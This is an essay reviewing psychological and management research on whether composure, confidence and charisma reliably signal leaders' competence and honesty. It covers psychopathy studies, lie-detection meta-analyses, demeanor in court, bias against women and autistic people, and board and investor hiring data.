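Pletzer and Abrahams also found that HEXACO, a newer model of personality, accounts for more of the differences in job performance than the Big Five does. It adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Javalagi, Newman and Li (2024), in *Personality and Leadership*, included this trait when they extended Judge's work to 120 samples on leader emergence and 116 on effectiveness. Honesty-humility is closer than emotional stability to what stewardship requires, because someone who is free of worry can still cheat.

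Muller, Hall and Winterberg (2026) compared which traits predict 11 kinds of bad behaviour at work. Their calmness scale, called Adjustment, mainly predicted poor performance. People with low scores were more likely to do poor work, miss work or misuse their time. Other scales better predicted open misconduct and mistreatment of colleagues. The best included "Mischievous", for charming people who test limits, and "Leisurely", for people who seem cooperative but privately resist. Two of the researchers work for Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells these tests, so they have an interest in finding that the scales work. If they are right, an assessor can infer something about a person's reliability from their emotional stability, but much less about their honesty.

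Emotional stability predicts who emerges as a leader and who leads effectively about equally well, but some traits predict only emergence. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissistic people are more likely to emerge as leaders, which their extraversion explained, but are no more effective on average. An interview panel drawn to an assured, outgoing candidate may be responding to a trait that helps people get the job without making them better at it.

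The evidence is more favorable for self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behavior to suit the people present. Across 55 samples with 9,029 people, Lei, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Do Chameleons Lead Better?*, found that high self-monitors were more likely to emerge as leaders and were also more effective. Leaders have to calm frightened teams and persuade reluctant ones, and controlling how they come across helps. An executive whose calm is partly a performance doesn't necessarily lead badly, but a self-monitor can perform calm for an assessor as easily as for a team.

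### Leaders who feel little fear

Some people are calm because very little frightens them. Adam Smith suspected that such people also feel less for others, and research on psychopathy offers a way to test this. Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes lack of empathy, deceitfulness, shallow emotion and impulsiveness, and people can have it to varying degrees.

*Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two forms of psychopathy that psychologists commonly distinguish. People with primary psychopathy are cold, dominant, fearless and low in anxiety, while those with secondary psychopathy are impulsive and hostile, and react strongly to stress. An assessor who relied on composure would probably reject people with the secondary form but might be impressed by those with the primary form.

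*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples to test whether people with psychopathic tendencies become leaders and how well they lead. People with these tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective once they led. They were also less likely to practise transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop, and this relationship was stronger than the other two. The researchers concluded that worries about psychopaths running companies may be overblown. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that every executive suite is full of them.

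The results differed for men and women, which the averages don't show. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and scored slightly higher on effectiveness, while women with the same tendencies were no more likely to lead and scored lower on effectiveness. Landay and Harms see this as a double standard, in which people reward men for behaviour that they punish in women. If so, some of the effectiveness scores reflect the raters' expectations as well as the leaders' work. Harms told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopathic tendencies in leaders had no relation to a company's profits, but that subordinates "will still hate them".

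The relationships were also curved. Landay and Harms think there may be a best level of psychopathic tendencies for a leader, because a little boldness helps someone make hard decisions when fear holds other people back. This is a reasonable guess, but the curves were slight, and a leader can presumably be bold without being callous.

*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025), a larger and more recent meta-analysis, is less reassuring. It combined 166 samples totalling 49,350 people and found that people with more psychopathic traits did substantially worse work, helped their colleagues less and did more to harm their organisations. It covered workers in general, not only leaders, which may partly explain why its results were stronger. People whose traits make them very hard to work with may never get promoted, so they would be missing from studies of leaders.

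Roth and Klehe found that secondary psychopathy, the agitated type, did more damage than primary psychopathy, the calm type, for most outcomes. Among people with psychopathic traits, the calmer ones therefore generally seem to be better workers, which fits the evidence that emotional stability helps performance a little. But primary psychopathy was still harmful, so a lack of anxiety does not make up for a lack of concern for other people.

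Researchers have also tried to separate fearless dominance, or boldness, from the rest of psychopathy. The trait combines social confidence, resistance to stress and a taste for adventure. In 2012, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues found that, among 42 US presidents, those whom experts rated higher in fearless dominance also got better ratings from historians for leadership, persuasiveness and handling crises. This is one of the few findings that connect low fear with decisions on which many lives depended. However, the experts knew how each presidency had turned out, and may have remembered successful presidents as bolder than they were. This outcome bias could produce some of the correlation even if boldness had no effect.

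Sarah Francis Smith's thesis, *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, which Lilienfeld supervised, examined three components of psychopathy, namely boldness, meanness and disinhibition (poor impulse control). Boldness was associated with desirable behaviour at work, while meanness and disinhibition were associated with worse leadership styles and more behaviour that harms the organisation. These results count against the simplest version of Adam Smith's suspicion, that fearless people always care less about others. If that were true, boldness should have been associated with the same bad behaviour as meanness.

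Critics doubt that fearless dominance belongs in psychopathy. Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued in 2012 that it has little connection with the antisocial behaviour at the center of psychopathy, and looks much more like a mixture of emotional stability and extraversion. On their view, research on fearless dominance only adds to the evidence that stable, outgoing people tend to do fairly well as leaders, and can't show that psychopathy has benefits.

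Defenders reply that boldness matters because of how it combines with other traits. In PsyPost's *The psychopathic path to success*, the psychologist Christopher Patrick accepts that a bold person is not necessarily a psychopath, but he thinks someone who is also very mean and disinhibited could use social confidence to hide those traits and so do well in leadership.

The benefits of boldness also seem to depend on the person's other qualities. Genau-Hagebölling, Meurs and colleagues (2023), in *Fearless dominance and leader effectiveness*, studied 239 leaders, their superiors and 457 of their subordinates. Among highly educated leaders, those with more fearless dominance had more political skill, the ability to understand and influence people at work, which went with better job and team performance. Among leaders with little education, the relationship was reversed. They connect these findings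 with the psychologist David Lykken's argument that fearless children could become heroes or criminals, depending on how well their parents and others socialised them.

Kückelhaus, Blickle and Meurs conclude that fearless dominance can benefit leaders, subordinates and organisations when it comes with social competence. That may be true of ordinary management, but political skill can do harm as well as good in someone who controls a dangerous technology. An executive could use it to persuade a reluctant team to stop a launch or to talk an engineer out of reporting a failed test. Superiors and subordinates may also have rated politically skilled leaders more highly because those leaders were good at making an impression.

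## What do observers read into a calm or emotional manner, and how often are they right?

Bosses and subordinates who rate a leader see the leader's manner as well as the results, so their ratings depend partly on what they infer from a calm or emotional manner. Psychologists can study such inferences without knowing whether they are correct, for example by showing people an actor and asking what they think of him. Checking the inferences is harder because researchers have to know the truth about the person being observed. They can rarely know whether someone has good judgment, but they can fairly easily know whether someone is being honest, since they can ask some people to lie and others to tell the truth.

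### Anger, sadness and status

The best-known experiments suggest that whether showing a strong emotion lowers a person's standing with observers depends on the emotion. Tiedens (2001), in *Anger and Advancement Versus Sadness and Subjugation*, showed 54 students one of two clips from President Clinton's grand jury testimony about Monica Lewinsky. In one, he looked straight into the camera and angrily called the behaviour of opposing lawyers unfair. In the other, he hung his head and said that the relationship had been wrong. Students who saw the angry clip were more willing to let him stay in office. When asked afterwards, though, the students said that sadness would have served him better than anger.

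Clinton said different things in the two clips, so Tiedens had an actor give the same speech about terrorism to 76 students, either angrily or sadly. On an 11-point scale, students rated their likelihood of voting for him at 5.0 when he was angry and 3.7 when he was sad.

In another experiment, 91 business students watched a job applicant describe how he and a coworker had lost an important client, mostly because the two got separated in traffic on the way to a meeting. The two versions differed in a single sentence, where the applicant said he had felt either angry, or sad and guilty. Students suggested an average salary of $53,700 for the angry man and $41,330 for the sad one, and thought the angry man should have a higher position. But only 19 percent would have hired the angry man, compared with 38 percent for the sad one.

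Tiedens concluded that anger makes people seem more competent and less likable, and that observers give status to people who seem competent. She also asked 125 other people to read the applicant's story, and they held him less responsible for losing the client when he felt angry than when he felt sad or guilty. Anger may therefore have helped him by suggesting that someone else was at fault. An executive who says he is furious about a failed safety test could get the same benefit, even if he had cut the testing budget himself.

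These experiments compared anger with sadness but did not compare either with calm. The angry applicant was also fairly composed, since he only reported a past feeling. Tiedens suspected that hysterical or violent anger would have a different effect.

*Anger at work* (2024) describes four newer preregistered experiments with 3,852 people in total. In one, 1,411 people read about a meeting where someone opens a laptop against the rules and a colleague responds angrily, sadly or without emotion. Readers thought the angry colleague was less competent and deserved less status than the other two, and that the unemotional colleague had the most self-control. When the researchers reused the story of the lost client with 795 people, anger neither helped nor hurt the applicant.

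The newer experiments deserve more weight because they are much larger. They suggest that visible anger usually gains a worker nothing and often loses them some respect, which fits the belief in composure. But readers in two of the experiments assumed that an angry worker already had a higher rank than a sad one. That assumption has some basis, since the same article cites a survey in which high-status workers reported feeling less anger than low-status workers but were three times as likely to show it. Tiedens had found that software company employees whose colleagues saw them as often angry had more promotions and higher pay. Their success may have made it safe for them to be angry.

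### The emotions people expect of leaders

*Leader effectiveness may depend on emotional expression* (Ober, 2021) describes research in which Thomas Sy and Daan van Knippenberg asked people what leaders feel and express. People associated cheer, calm and pride with effective leaders, and anger, fear and remorse with ineffective ones. These expectations affected ratings most for leaders at the top of an organisation. Sy's explanation is that people know their immediate bosses well enough to judge them on their work, but rarely meet the chief executive and so rely on a general idea of what a leader should be like. An assessor who has an hour to interview a stranger is in a similar position.

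Some of these expectations would be unhelpful in someone who controls a dangerous technology. If a safety test failed because an executive ignored a warning, remorse would be a better sign than cheerfulness.

The preference for calm also varies with culture and with whether an organisation is growing or declining. Bencharit, Blevins and colleagues (2025), in *Leader Choices Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect More During Organizational Growth*, compared European Americans, East Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. In two of their three studies, with 449 and 558 participants, people read about a growing or declining student organisation or business, then chose an excited, calm or neutral candidate to lead it. When the organisation was growing, both American groups chose the excited candidate more often, and the calm one less often, than the Hong Kong Chinese did. When it was declining,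 the differences between the groups disappeared.

Bencharit and colleagues had predicted this because they think people choose leaders who show the emotions their culture values, but become more open to alternatives when things go badly. The choices were hypothetical, and running a student club is very different from running a company. Still, the same calm candidate did better or worse depending on who was choosing and how the organisation was doing, neither of which is evidence of the candidate's judgment.

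A leader's emotion can also give people useful information. Van Kleef, Homan and colleagues (2009), in *Searing sentiment or cold calculation?*, put 140 students into four-person teams that had to protect an airspace in a computer simulation, under a leader who showed either anger or happiness. Teams whose members wanted to understand situations thoroughly did better with the angry leader, because they took the anger as a sign that their work was not good enough. Teams whose members wanted this less did better with the happy leader, whose mood they seemed to catch. If this carries over to companies, an executive who stays pleasant after a failed test may mislead the most attentive engineers about how serious it is. The experiment did not include a leader who was simply calm, so it can't show how teams would have done under one.

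### Why confidence persuades

People often treat confidence as evidence of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities closely matched how often the stocks rose, while the other's were too extreme. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more, although his forecasts would have had a worse Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy.

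Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is reasonable in everyday life, because someone who knows the way to the station usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing. It fails when people are confident without knowing much. In a series of experiments and classroom studies in 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own ability gained higher status in their groups, because their teammates also overestimated it. In recordings of some of the groups at work, overconfident members talked more, offered more answers, sounded more certain and seemed calm and relaxed.

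This is direct evidence that observers can mistake a calm manner for competence. The overconfident members were probably not acting, since they believed in their own ability. Their calm resembles that of the executive who is at ease because she wrongly believes a backup system was installed, and an assessor trained to spot a forced smile would not notice anything wrong.

Early evidence was mixed on whether overconfident people lose their standing once others find out how little they know. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people evaluate witnesses who made a mistake in their testimony. The mistake hurt witnesses more if they had been confident about the mistaken detail, and a witness who had been unsure of it could end up seeming more credible than a confident one. But in 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore found that people in groups kept much of their status even after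 their teammates saw that they had been overconfident.

In 2019, Tenney, Moore, Anderson and others compared the effects of spoken and nonverbal confidence. Participants evaluated possible advisers or collaborators who expressed confidence or caution, either in words or through their manner, and then learned how well these people had performed. At first, both forms of confidence earned better evaluations. After participants saw the results, they rated people who had overstated their ability in words below those who had been cautious, but they still rated people who had only looked confident above those who had looked cautious.

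Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If an executive says she is 95 percent sure that the shutdown mechanism works and it then fails, people can hold her to that number. If she only leans back and speaks evenly, she has made no claim that could prove false. In the experiments, nonverbal overconfidence did hurt people when it was clearly tied to a specific claim that others could check. An assessor who asks the executive for a probability and writes it down can therefore tell much more easily later whether her confidence was misplaced.

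### How well people detect lies

The largest body of evidence on whether observers read people correctly comes from experiments on lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. In studies that used equal numbers of truths and lies, a judgment that someone was telling the truth was also correct only about 54 percent of the time.

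Bond and DePaulo point out that this ability isn't negligible by the standards of social psychology, where most effects are smaller. But it is of little use to someone deciding whether a particular executive is telling the truth about a particular test.

Seeing a speaker does not seem to help people detect lies. In experiments comparing formats, people who watched a silent video did worse than those who read a transcript, and people who could both see and hear the speaker had no statistically significant advantage over readers. Bond and DePaulo think that seeing the speaker encourages people to rely on a stereotype of the liar as a tormented person who fidgets, avoids eye contact and can hardly speak. Most liars don't fit this stereotype, because most lies are small and cause little distress.

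Observers might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because good signs hardly exist. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compared these explanations and mainly supported the second. People's judgments roughly followed the behaviours that do accompany lying, but those behaviours were too weakly connected with it to help much. In a 2003 meta-analysis, DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs and found that most had little or no connection with deceit. Liars were slightly more tense on average, so a calm manner is only very weak evidence of honesty.

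Experience does not appear to solve the problem either. The National Communication Association reports that police officers do no better than college students in these experiments, and that training in nonverbal communication helps little.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine has tried to explain why accuracy at detecting lies is so consistently just above chance. He thinks most people lie well, but a few are very bad liars who usually give themselves away. If observers always caught one liar in six and guessed about everyone else, they would be right about 54 percent of the time when half the statements were lies.

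Levine also found that some people seem sincere to nearly everyone and others arouse suspicion whatever they say, and that these impressions hold across audiences and cultures. For most people, looking honest is unrelated to being honest. He and his colleagues identified 11 signs that together make someone seem sincere or insincere. Among them, confidence and composure make people look sincere, while tension, fidgeting and hesitation make them look dishonest. Observers did well when honest people looked honest and liars looked dishonest, and did worse than chance when the appearances were reversed. An assessor's accuracy may therefore depend mostly on which candidates they assess.

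A later analysis casts doubt on the idea that some people are transparent. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* used several statements from each speaker and more than 45,000 judgments. Some statements were much easier to judge than others, but speakers did not differ in how easy they were to judge overall, so someone who tells one obvious lie may tell the next convincingly. Differences between observers accounted for less than 0.01 percent of the variation in accuracy but 46 percent of the variation in confidence. An experienced director who says she can always tell is therefore probably expressing confidence rather than describing unusual accuracy.

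Critics of this research often object that students telling trivial lies in a laboratory have nothing to fear, and that a liar with a career at stake would show more strain. DePaulo's meta-analysis gives this some support, because signs of lying were clearer when people were strongly motivated to succeed. But honest people with a lot at stake are nervous too. Bond and DePaulo found that people motivated to be believed looked more deceptive, and they suggest that an honest person who worries about being believed can start to look like a stereotypical liar.

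Observers can detect lies far better when they also know a speaker's incentives. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people who knew a speaker's incentives to lie, and also saw the speaker's behaviour, detected lies almost perfectly. The researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, and real incentives rarely predict it so well. But an assessor can often find out what an executive stands to gain from a launch, and this may be more useful than watching how the executive behaves.

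### Demeanor evidence in court

Courts have relied on demeanor for centuries. Bond and DePaulo quote model instructions that tell American jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying". Appeal courts usually accept a trial judge's view of who was telling the truth, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appeal judges did not. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985).

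There is a serious case for the practice. A transcript leaves out sarcasm, hesitation and emphasis, so it can distort what a witness meant. Lawyers watch a witness's reactions during cross-examination to decide what to ask next. Some people may also find it harder to lie in front of the person they are accusing. In *R. v. N.S.* (2012), which concerned a witness who wished to testify in a niqab, most of the Supreme Court of Canada's judges would not abandon the assumption that seeing a witness's face matters to a fair trial. They thought the evidence before them was too limited to overturn such a long-established practice, and they left trial judges to decide case by case.

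In 1991, the American law professor Olin Guy Wellborn reviewed the experiments then available and concluded that ordinary people do not judge credibility better when they can watch a witness, and may do worse. Some judges have come to agree. In a 2018 asylum case in the English Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Leggatt wrote that using a witness's demeanor to infer whether they are telling the truth is usually unreliable and often dangerous. He thought judges should concentrate on whether the account is consistent with itself and with the other evidence.

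Wellborn and Leggatt have the stronger argument about lying, since the experiments undermine the belief that watching a witness adds much to the other evidence. The experiments do not show that juries are right only 54 percent of the time, because jurors hear days of evidence, including documents and other witnesses, while most participants in experiments hear a stranger speak briefly. Tone of voice can still help jurors understand what a witness is claiming, even if they can't judge from it whether the claim is true. Likewise, the assessor has good reason to interview an executive in person but much less reason to score how the executive looked.

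### Who loses when observers reward composure

When observers reward composure, their mistakes harm some groups more often than others, whereas random mistakes would affect all groups equally.

Observers may judge women more harshly than men for the same anger. In 2008, Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann showed people a job interview similar to the one Tiedens had used, but with both male and female applicants. Participants suggested a salary of about $38,000 for the angry man and about $23,500 for the angry woman. They tended to attribute a man's anger to his circumstances and a woman's to her personality. When the applicant gave an outside reason for the anger, participants no longer penalized women for it. Brescoll argued in a later review that beliefs about women's emotions are a fundamental barrier to their success as leaders.

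Other studies have had mixed results. *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* replicated the finding that angry women lose status relative to angry men, and extended it to women of several races. In three of the experiments in *Anger at work*, however, observers treated angry men and women alike, even though one was designed to be large enough to detect the effect Brescoll and Uhlmann had reported. Sy and van Knippenberg found that people rated women as more effective than men when neither showed negative emotions. Whether observers still penalize women more than men for anger is therefore uncertain, but an assessor can guard against this bias by asking every candidate who shows anger what caused it.

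Job applicants from other cultures can be at a disadvantage in the United States because they seem too calm. Bencharit and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, European Americans were more likely than Hong Kong Chinese to hire excited applicants over calm ones, partly because they found excited applicants more trustworthy and knowledgeable. They also cite a 2016 study in which top leaders in the United States were over six times more likely than those in China to have an excited smile in their official photographs. Someone who grew up where restraint is polite may therefore strike an American panel as lacking drive. The gap may be narrowing, since European Americans now say they value calm feelings as much as East Asians do, or even more. It is less clear that their behaviour has changed.

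Observers also misread autistic people, some of whom avoid eye contact, make repetitive movements or show little expression. Alliyza Lim, Robyn Young and Neil Brewer recorded interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults and showed each of 1,410 people one recording. On average, viewers judged the autistic adults more deceptive and less credible. Noah Sasson and colleagues found in 2017 that people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of others when they could see or hear them, but not when they only read a transcript. A written answer about the shutdown mechanism would probably be a fairer test for autistic candidates, and perhaps for all candidates.

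The remaining group is people with good reason to be upset. Radke and Hanson (2025), in *Women are derogated for expressing group-based anger which undermines collective action*, studied how people react to a woman who is angry about gender inequality. PsyPost's *Women face backlash when expressing anger about gender inequality* describes their two studies, in which 481 participants read an invented newspaper article about a political candidate. She campaigned on gender inequality in every version of the article but was angry about it in only some. Participants judged her more harshly when she was angry.

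Composure can make a person seem less credible. A 2019 meta-analysis by Faye Nitschke and colleagues found that people consider women who report a rape more credible when the women are visibly distressed than when they are controlled. Observers seem to expect certain emotions in a given situation and to distrust people who don't show them. The readers in *Anger at work* also thought better of anger when it was a response to someone else's clear wrongdoing.

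Observers can apply such a standard fairly only if they know the situation. An engineer who has read the results of a failed test may be frightened for a good reason, but a panel that has not read them will see only that she is agitated and will hold it against her.

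## Do boards and investors give too much weight to charm and delivery?

Boards and investors can lose a great deal by misjudging someone, whereas most participants in experiments on first impressions lose nothing. They also usually have a candidate's record or a company's figures to consult. If a person's manner still misleads boards and investors, an assessor with less time and information should expect to be misled too.

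The best studies of boards and investors are about charm, warmth and enthusiasm, which are different from composure. Charisma is the power to win followers through values, emotion and symbols, and a charismatic speaker may be composed or may shout and weep. A warm, excited sales pitch is nearly the opposite of a calm one. These studies therefore test whether manner in general misleads people who choose leaders and companies, and only a few of their figures concern composure.

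### Whom boards hire

In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) studied 2,603 assessments by ghSMART, the consulting firm that had graded the 316 candidates in their earlier study of which chief executives succeed. This time they included candidates for other senior jobs, such as chief financial officer, and examined whom the companies hired.

Candidates who got a good grade for one trait tended to get good grades for the others, so Kaplan and Sorensen used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions along which many ratings vary together. Four dimensions accounted for about half of the variation in the grades.

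| Dimension | Traits at one end | Traits at the other end | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | High grades for everything | Low grades for everything | 32% |
| Interpersonal or execution | Respect, openness to criticism, listening, teamwork | Aggressiveness, speed, initiative | 10% |
| Charismatic or analytical | Enthusiasm, persuasion | Analytical skill, attention to detail | 5% |
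| Strategic or managerial | Strategic vision, creativity | Attention to detail, holding people accountable | 4% |

General ability is a separate dimension, so the other three describe which way a candidate leans. A very able candidate can be good at both listening and getting things done.

In their 2017 working paper, Kaplan and Sorensen found that candidates rated highly for calm tended to have more general ability and to lean towards the interpersonal end of the second dimension. Calm had almost no connection with charisma, and calm candidates were more often good listeners than captivating speakers. A board that prefers interpersonal skill may therefore also prefer calm people without meaning to.

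Companies hired or kept about 60 percent of the candidates. Kaplan and Sorensen estimated that candidates for chief executive were 25 percent more likely to get the job if they were one standard deviation higher in general ability, and 18 percent more likely if they were one standard deviation further towards the interpersonal end. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) Kaplan and Sorensen found no clear link between charisma and becoming chief executive once they accounted for candidates' gender, industry experience and whether they already worked for the company.

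Kaplan and Sorensen conclude that boards give too much weight to interpersonal skill. Their argument needs both of their studies. The earlier one found that execution skill predicted success. The later one showed that boards favor interpersonal skill, but it did not measure how well anyone performed.

It isn't clear that charm misled these boards. If a pleasant manner at interview had misled directors, it should have helped outsiders, whom they hardly knew, more than people who already worked at the company. The estimates were similar, at 16 percent for outsiders and 21 percent for insiders. Even the chief executives whom boards hired leaned slightly towards execution compared with the average candidate in the whole sample, though less than the other people considered for the same jobs.

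The traits at the interpersonal end also include much more than charm. ghSMART's guidelines describe someone open to criticism as a person who "often solicits feedback and reacts calmly to receiving criticism." An engineer who found a fault in a shutdown mechanism would want to report it to someone like that. Kaplan and Sorensen measured commercial success, and boards that hire good listeners may be trading some speed for better stewardship, knowingly or not.

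Still, the working paper mentions that two senior ghSMART executives used its results and their own experience to recommend that executives work hard to seem likable in interviews. If candidates follow this advice, likability will become a less reliable sign of how they treat people at work.

### Calm candidates before and after 2009

The case that boards overvalue charm looks weaker in a larger sample. In *Have CEOs Changed?*, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) extended the data to 4,939 assessments from 2000 to 2019, including 1,299 of candidates for chief executive. After they adjusted for gender, the type of company and whether the candidate already held the job, interpersonal skill no longer clearly predicted who became chief executive. One extra standard deviation of interpersonal skill was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of being hired, with a plausible range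 from about 1 point lower to 4 points higher. General ability was associated with an increase of about 6 points, and already holding the job with an increase of 43.

Interpersonal skill did help candidates for jobs below chief executive and chief financial officer, by about 4 points. Companies that listed staffing among their three main concerns tended to hire chief executives with stronger interpersonal skills, which looks like a sensible match.

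Decressin and colleagues also report average grades for calm, both for all chief executive candidates and for those who were hired. An A is 4, an A− is 3.7 and a B+ is 3.3. The last column below is calculated from those averages and the number of people in each group. It includes a few candidates whose outcome the researchers could not establish.

| Period | All candidates | Hired | Everyone else |
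|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | 3.64 | 3.62 | about 3.66 |
| 2009 and later | 3.50 | 3.56 | about 3.45 |

Before 2009, the people boards hired were no calmer than the people they turned down. Afterwards, the people they hired were slightly calmer, by about a third of the difference between an A− and an A. Nobody has tested whether a gap this small could be due to chance. Boards may have started to value calm after the financial crisis. But they also selected more strongly for general ability in the later period, and since ability and calm often go together, that may explain the gap instead.

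There is little sign that these boards gave too much weight to calm, although ghSMART's grades reflect candidates' past performance under pressure, not how calm they looked to the directors.

Boards also seem to value charm less than they used to. The average persuasion grade of the chief executives they hired fell from 3.61 to 3.45. Later hires were also more analytical and less charismatic, though still more charismatic than the average candidate for any job.

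### Excited founders

Investors in very young companies have few results to examine, so a founder's manner may matter more to them. *Persuading Investors* (Hu and Ma, 2025) uses 1,139 videos that founders made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. Accelerators are programs that give new companies a small investment and some help. Most of the videos lasted little more than a minute. Each accelerator gave every company it accepted a standard sum, so its only decision was whether to invest.

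Software rated the founders' faces ten times a second for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. It also rated how positive and how excited their voices sounded, and counted words that suggested warmth, ability, or a positive or negative outlook. Hu and Ma combined these measures into a single score for delivery. When people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software on which pitch was more positive about 90 percent of the time.

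The score depends mostly on the voice. It had a correlation of 0.91 with vocal excitement and 0.88 with a positive tone of voice, but only 0.08 with happy facial expressions. Hu and Ma describe the excitement scale as "exciting versus calm", so a founder who explained a good idea in a calm voice would usually have scored low.

Accelerators funded 8.5 percent of the applicants. Founders whose delivery was one standard deviation more positive were three percentage points more likely to get funding, an increase of 35 percent on that baseline. Among the fifth of founders with the most positive delivery, 12.3 percent got funding, compared with 6.1 percent of the fifth with the least positive. The effect hardly changed when Hu and Ma accounted for education, work history and experience of starting companies, which suggests that it isn't just a result of better founders giving better pitches.

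Investors were less likely to fund founders whose faces showed more sadness, anger, fear or disgust, and these expressions mattered more than looking happy did. Hiding fear would therefore have helped a frightened founder, as people who believe in composure would expect, but a calm founder would also have benefited from sounding excited.

Women's delivery affected decisions far more than men's when they pitched in single-sex teams. A standard deviation of more positive delivery went with a 17 percentage point higher chance of funding for all-women teams, compared with 1.8 points for all-men teams. When men and women pitched together, the women's delivery had no detectable effect. Hu and Ma suspect that investors were ignoring the women, although the sample was small. Speaking calmly about her company may thus reduce a woman's chance of funding more than it would a man's.

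### A lower bar for charming founders

Hu and Ma followed companies that had received early funding by 2017 and found that those with more positive pitches did worse, which suggests that an exciting pitch isn't a sign of a good company. For each standard deviation increase in positive delivery, companies were about 9 percentage points less likely to raise more venture capital and 4 points less likely to still have a working website in 2019. They also had roughly 15 percent fewer employees. Each comparison included between 132 and 174 companies.

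Enthusiasm may not have harmed these companies. Hu and Ma favor the explanation that investors set a lower bar for founders who impressed them. Suppose that company quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to delivery. An investor wants to fund every company above 60, but excited founders charm her into overrating their companies by 10 points. She therefore funds excited founders whose companies are actually above 50, but calm founders only if their companies are above 60.

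She will then fund half of the excited founders and 40 percent of the calm ones. The companies she funds will have an average quality of 75 if their founders were excited and 80 if they were calm. Excited founders get funded more often and their companies do worse, as Hu and Ma found, even though excitement did not change the quality of any company in this example.

This is one reason Hu and Ma do not claim that a passionate pitch causes a company to fail. The study did not randomly assign pitching styles to founders, and it compares only companies that had already received investment. It would be just as wrong to conclude that calm founders run better companies. In the example, calm and excited founders are equally good on average, and the calm founders who got money did better only because investors held them to a higher standard.

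The same pattern could appear even if investors were unbiased. Suppose the quality of excited founders' companies is spread evenly between 50 and 70, and that of calm founders' companies between 0 and 100. An investor who judges every company correctly and funds those above 60 will again fund half of the excited founders and 40 percent of the calm ones. The companies she funds will have an average quality of 65 for excited founders and 80 for calm ones. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their explanation depends on assumptions about how quality varies within each group.

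They also could not properly test whether exciting founders were more likely to build one of the few very large successes that provide much of a venture investor's profit, because most of the companies were too young to have been sold or listed on a stock exchange. An early look at the companies with the most funding and employees found either a similar negative relationship or no clear one.

### What the students believed

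To find out why delivery affects investors, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 business students at Yale who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten pitches, decided which companies to back and estimated each one's chance of survival. They earned points towards their course for choosing companies that did well and for making accurate estimates.

Hu and Ma concluded that 82 percent of the bias came from students' mistaken belief that an exciting founder's company was more likely to succeed. The other 18 percent came from taste, meaning that students preferred to back an exciting founder even if they thought the company no better.

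For each standard deviation of more positive delivery, students raised their estimate of a company's chance of survival by 2 percentage points. Among companies that had received funding, the same increase in positive delivery was associated with a survival rate 11.7 points lower, so the students' beliefs were off by 13.7 points. Each extra point of confidence in a company's survival made students about 2.2 points more likely to invest, so their mistaken beliefs produced a bias of 30.2 points. Delivery also made them 6.7 points more likely to invest when their beliefs were the same, so beliefs account for 82 percent of the total bias of 36.9 points.

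Most of the 13.7 point error comes from how badly the exciting founders' companies did, and little from how much the founders impressed the students. Beliefs matter less in a simpler comparison. Delivery raised the chance that a student would invest by 12.5 points overall, and by 6.7 points after Hu and Ma accounted for the student's beliefs, so beliefs explain a little under half of the effect in this comparison.

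Either way, part of the effect came through beliefs about the company, which is a problem for assessors who trust themselves to notice when they are being charmed. An investor can remind herself that enjoying a pitch isn't evidence, but if the pitch convinces her that the company will survive, she is likely to feel that she has made a business judgment.

### Charismatic chief executives

The best-known critic of boards' preference for charismatic leaders is Rakesh Khurana, who wrote *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002) while at Harvard Business School. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he studied the hiring and firing of chief executives at more than 850 of the largest American companies and interviewed executives, directors and recruiters. He concluded that boards increasingly wanted leaders whose fame and force of personality would impress analysts and journalists,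 even if their experience did not suit the company.

Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO* gives the example of the telephone company AT&T, which hired Michael Armstrong in 1997. Armstrong had run a defense contractor successfully for four years, and business magazines had photographed him on his Harley-Davidson. AT&T's market value rose by $4 billion on the day the board chose him. A board that wants a higher share price may have a reason to hire a celebrity, but a one-day rise only measures what investors expect.

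Studies of charismatic leaders and company performance have had mixed results. In 2001, David Waldman and colleagues found that companies with charismatic chief executives had higher profits when their environment was uncertain, but not when it was predictable. *Reconsidering the Charismatic CEO*, in strategy+business, describes a study of 150 German companies that found no direct link between charisma and performance, although charisma was related to other things that affect it.

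In a 2006 study of 128 chief executives, Bradley Agle and colleagues found that top managers tended to see their chief executive as charismatic after the company had done well, but companies with chief executives seen as charismatic did not go on to do better. People seem to find charisma in leaders who have already succeeded, so a simple correlation between charisma and performance can mislead, and the same could be true of composure.

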